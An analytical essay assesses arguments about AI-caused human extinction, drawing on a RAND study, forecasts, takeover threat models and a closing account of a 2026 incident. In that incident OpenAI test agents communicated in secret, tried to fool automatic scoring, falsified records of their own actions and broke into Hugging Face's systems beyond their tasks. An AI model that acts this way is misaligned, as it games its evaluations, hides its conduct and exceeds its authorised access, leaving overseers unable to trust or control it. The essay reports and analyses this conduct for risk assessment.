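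Anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction has to explain more than an enormous disaster. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people live in many places and different circumstances, so anyone making this argument must also show why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

Suppose a disaster leaves 500 isolated communities, and each has an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is

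0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

For a 50% chance of extinction, each community would need a 99.86% chance of dying out. The death toll depends on what happens to the average person, but humanity goes extinct only if even the best-protected community dies out.

The result changes if the communities' chances of survival aren't independent. Heating the whole atmosphere would threaten all 500 in the same way. So would an AI that kept looking for survivors, which a virus can't do. That is why RAND's fourth requirement matters so much. If an AI attacked with a pandemic while it still needed people to run power stations and data centres, their deaths would probably shut it down before it could finish.

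Robots could eventually remove this obstacle. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND considers whether a software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for hostile AI. But robots that can deliver parcels couldn't necessarily mine copper, repair a turbine and make new chips, and an AI without human help would need all three.

Forecasters also treat the two outcomes as very different. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to calculate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one happened, would end in extinction, which is 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. The figures for AI are much higher. Dividing the tournament's median estimate for extinction by AI by its median for an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. This method is crude,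 but the higher figures for AI make sense if forecasters think an AI, unlike a virus, might pursue the survivors.

The survivors might not be safe either. RAND's report acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What "cannot rule out" means

RAND's phrase about pathogens, that extinction can't be ruled out, is consistent with a chance of one in a million or one in ten, so it isn't an estimate, though it is easy to mistake for one. The expected loss of life is 100,000 times greater if the chance is one in ten.

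RAND's method couldn't have produced a probability. That would have required estimating the chance that an AI seeks extinction, the chance that it has the other three capabilities, and the chance that it then succeeds. The team studied only what success would require. Their verdict on nuclear war, "no plausible way", doesn't mean the probability is zero, because their reasoning could be mistaken.

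The phrase can still justify a precaution. In OpenAI's announcement about Astra, doubt about the model's cyber capabilities was enough to require stronger safeguards. That is sensible when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. Vermeer applies similar reasoning to extinction. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. But he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever turned against people.

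### Means nobody has thought of

A common objection to RAND's study is that it tries to predict the methods of something far cleverer than its authors. A superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three dangers that people already worry about. Experts in 1900 could have studied whether a single bomb might destroy a city and found no plausible way to do it. A list of known methods therefore covers only some of the ways to cause extinction.

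The second part of the objection needs no new science. Conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could get rid of people later, at any pace, with nobody able to resist. It would already control the physical systems it needed and would no longer have to hide.

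This is a good reason not to treat RAND's findings as an upper limit on the risk. But it shifts the argument to whether an AI could take control, which RAND didn't study, and whether it would then have any reason to kill people who were no longer a threat.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) defends the appeal to unknown methods against a critic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that by hypothesis we can't yet conceive of. It answers that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it doesn't show that the threat is probable. If the answer to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would find another way, no discovery in physics or biology could count against the claim, which would then rest entirely on the general argument that a sufficiently superior intelligence wins.

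RAND's requirements for extinction are more useful here than its scenarios, because most of them also apply to unknown methods. Any weapon would have to reach the most isolated people on Earth, and the AI would have to keep its own machines running afterwards if it is to survive. Someone who says that a superintelligence would manage this needn't name the weapon, but should be able to say what would maintain the machines in place of human engineers.

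### What could count as evidence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has objected that artificial general intelligence is too ill-defined to evaluate scientifically. Vermeer writes that his team doubted the forecasts' value for making policy, so it chose a hypothesis that a single well-described scenario could refute.

A convincing scenario would disprove that hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because three people might just not have thought of it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The team's own result is ambiguous, since they found a way to kill everyone but couldn't say what AI would contribute.

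Nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone without building one, but some steps in the argument for it have observable consequences. If MIRI is right, models should more often pursue goals persistently, deceive testers and collude with each other as they improve. Some people now expect that by early 2027, AI agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

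The difficulty is that the theory also explains good behaviour, since a clever system might be waiting for its chance. But the arithmetic that keeps a sceptic from being converted by incidents he expected also limits this explanation. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a takeover at 10% and thinks there is an even chance of seeing serious deception this year. If seeing it would raise her estimate to 15%, not seeing it must lower her estimate to 5%, because

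0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%.

Someone who thinks good behaviour is weak evidence of safety must also have expected bad behaviour all along, so she can't be much alarmed when it appears. Some sceptical claims are easier to test. Anyone who said before 2026 that AI systems would never work together against their operators' wishes has since been proved wrong.

### Chances to intervene

If the route to extinction is long and requires control of factories, power stations and weapons, people should have many chances to stop it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call these chances "checkpoints" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They accept that superintelligence might be possible and don't rule out extinction, arguing only that extinction is too unlikely to be a global priority.

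Richards and colleagues dispute the common assumption that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, for example, is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that included many animals more intelligent than plants. When one species does wipe out another, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other or changes its environment, and they argue that none of these applies to AI at present. Because people supply AI with energy, chips and buildings, they argue, a superintelligence would want to preserve us much as we want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.

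That would change only if mining, shipping, chip-making, construction and power generation were all automated. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. People could reconsider at every major step, and could refuse to let AI control weapons of mass destruction. To guard against AI manipulating people into helping it, Richards and colleagues recommend the kind of training and software that already protects people from email fraud.

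Swoboda and colleagues reply by distinguishing checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, which they think are nearly worthless. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

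This reply answers Schmidt's question well but is weaker against the point about dependence. An AI with a trillion dollars and no robots would have a great deal of influence, but it would still need people alive to make the chips it buys.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's case for an early checkpoint is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this is the most promising place to intervene, but intervening there would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining a model's workings can give plausible but misleading results. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

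People might also pass every checkpoint along the way without stopping. They would probably refuse a fully automated economy if anyone proposed it outright, but companies will instead automate one warehouse or mine at a time because it is cheaper, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. A slow route gives people more time, but this helps only if they know which steps matter.

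### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the attack, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company.

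OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat were trying to pass tasks that were impossible by mistake.

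Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, although early accounts had suggested they were looking for the test answers. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that could have spoiled their own results, because the information would help the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

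The investigators acknowledge that their data missed some of the activity and that they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall picture, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. OpenAI says its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", though it adds that they were running with reduced safeguards.

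The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that AI agents will act beyond what their operators authorised. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway. Nobody had told them to attack, and nobody had to make them want to do harm. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits MIRI's claim that a system can become dangerous simply by pursuing a goal persistently.

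The attack also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to Kraus, that other capable agents might join a rogue one instead of stopping it. Hundreds of agents cooperated even though they were supposed to work separately. But they were all trying to beat the same scoring system, so cooperation served most of them. Agents working for rival companies would have less in common, and the July records can't show what they would do.

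People missed some of the checkpoints and used others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. This is some evidence that defences at the target can work when those at the source fail, at least against today's agents.

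The agents never came close to lasting control. Their activity died down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI paid for and people maintained. They weren't especially good strategists. They assumed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier and left Hugging Face alone. There is also no sign that they had an aim that would have outlasted the test, let alone that they wanted to kill anyone.

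Carlsmith's model gives a rough idea of how much such evidence should matter. Suppose the attack persuades a reader to raise his third premise, that AI systems which never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do, from 40% to 60%. The overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Even certainty about that premise would raise it only to about 13%, because the premise that people permanently lose power would still be at 40%. The reader might raise that figure too, if she thought OpenAI's missed warnings showed how people would behave when more was at stake. But the model ends with disempowerment, so to argue for extinction she would still have to explain why the AI would want everyone dead and how it would keep running without them.
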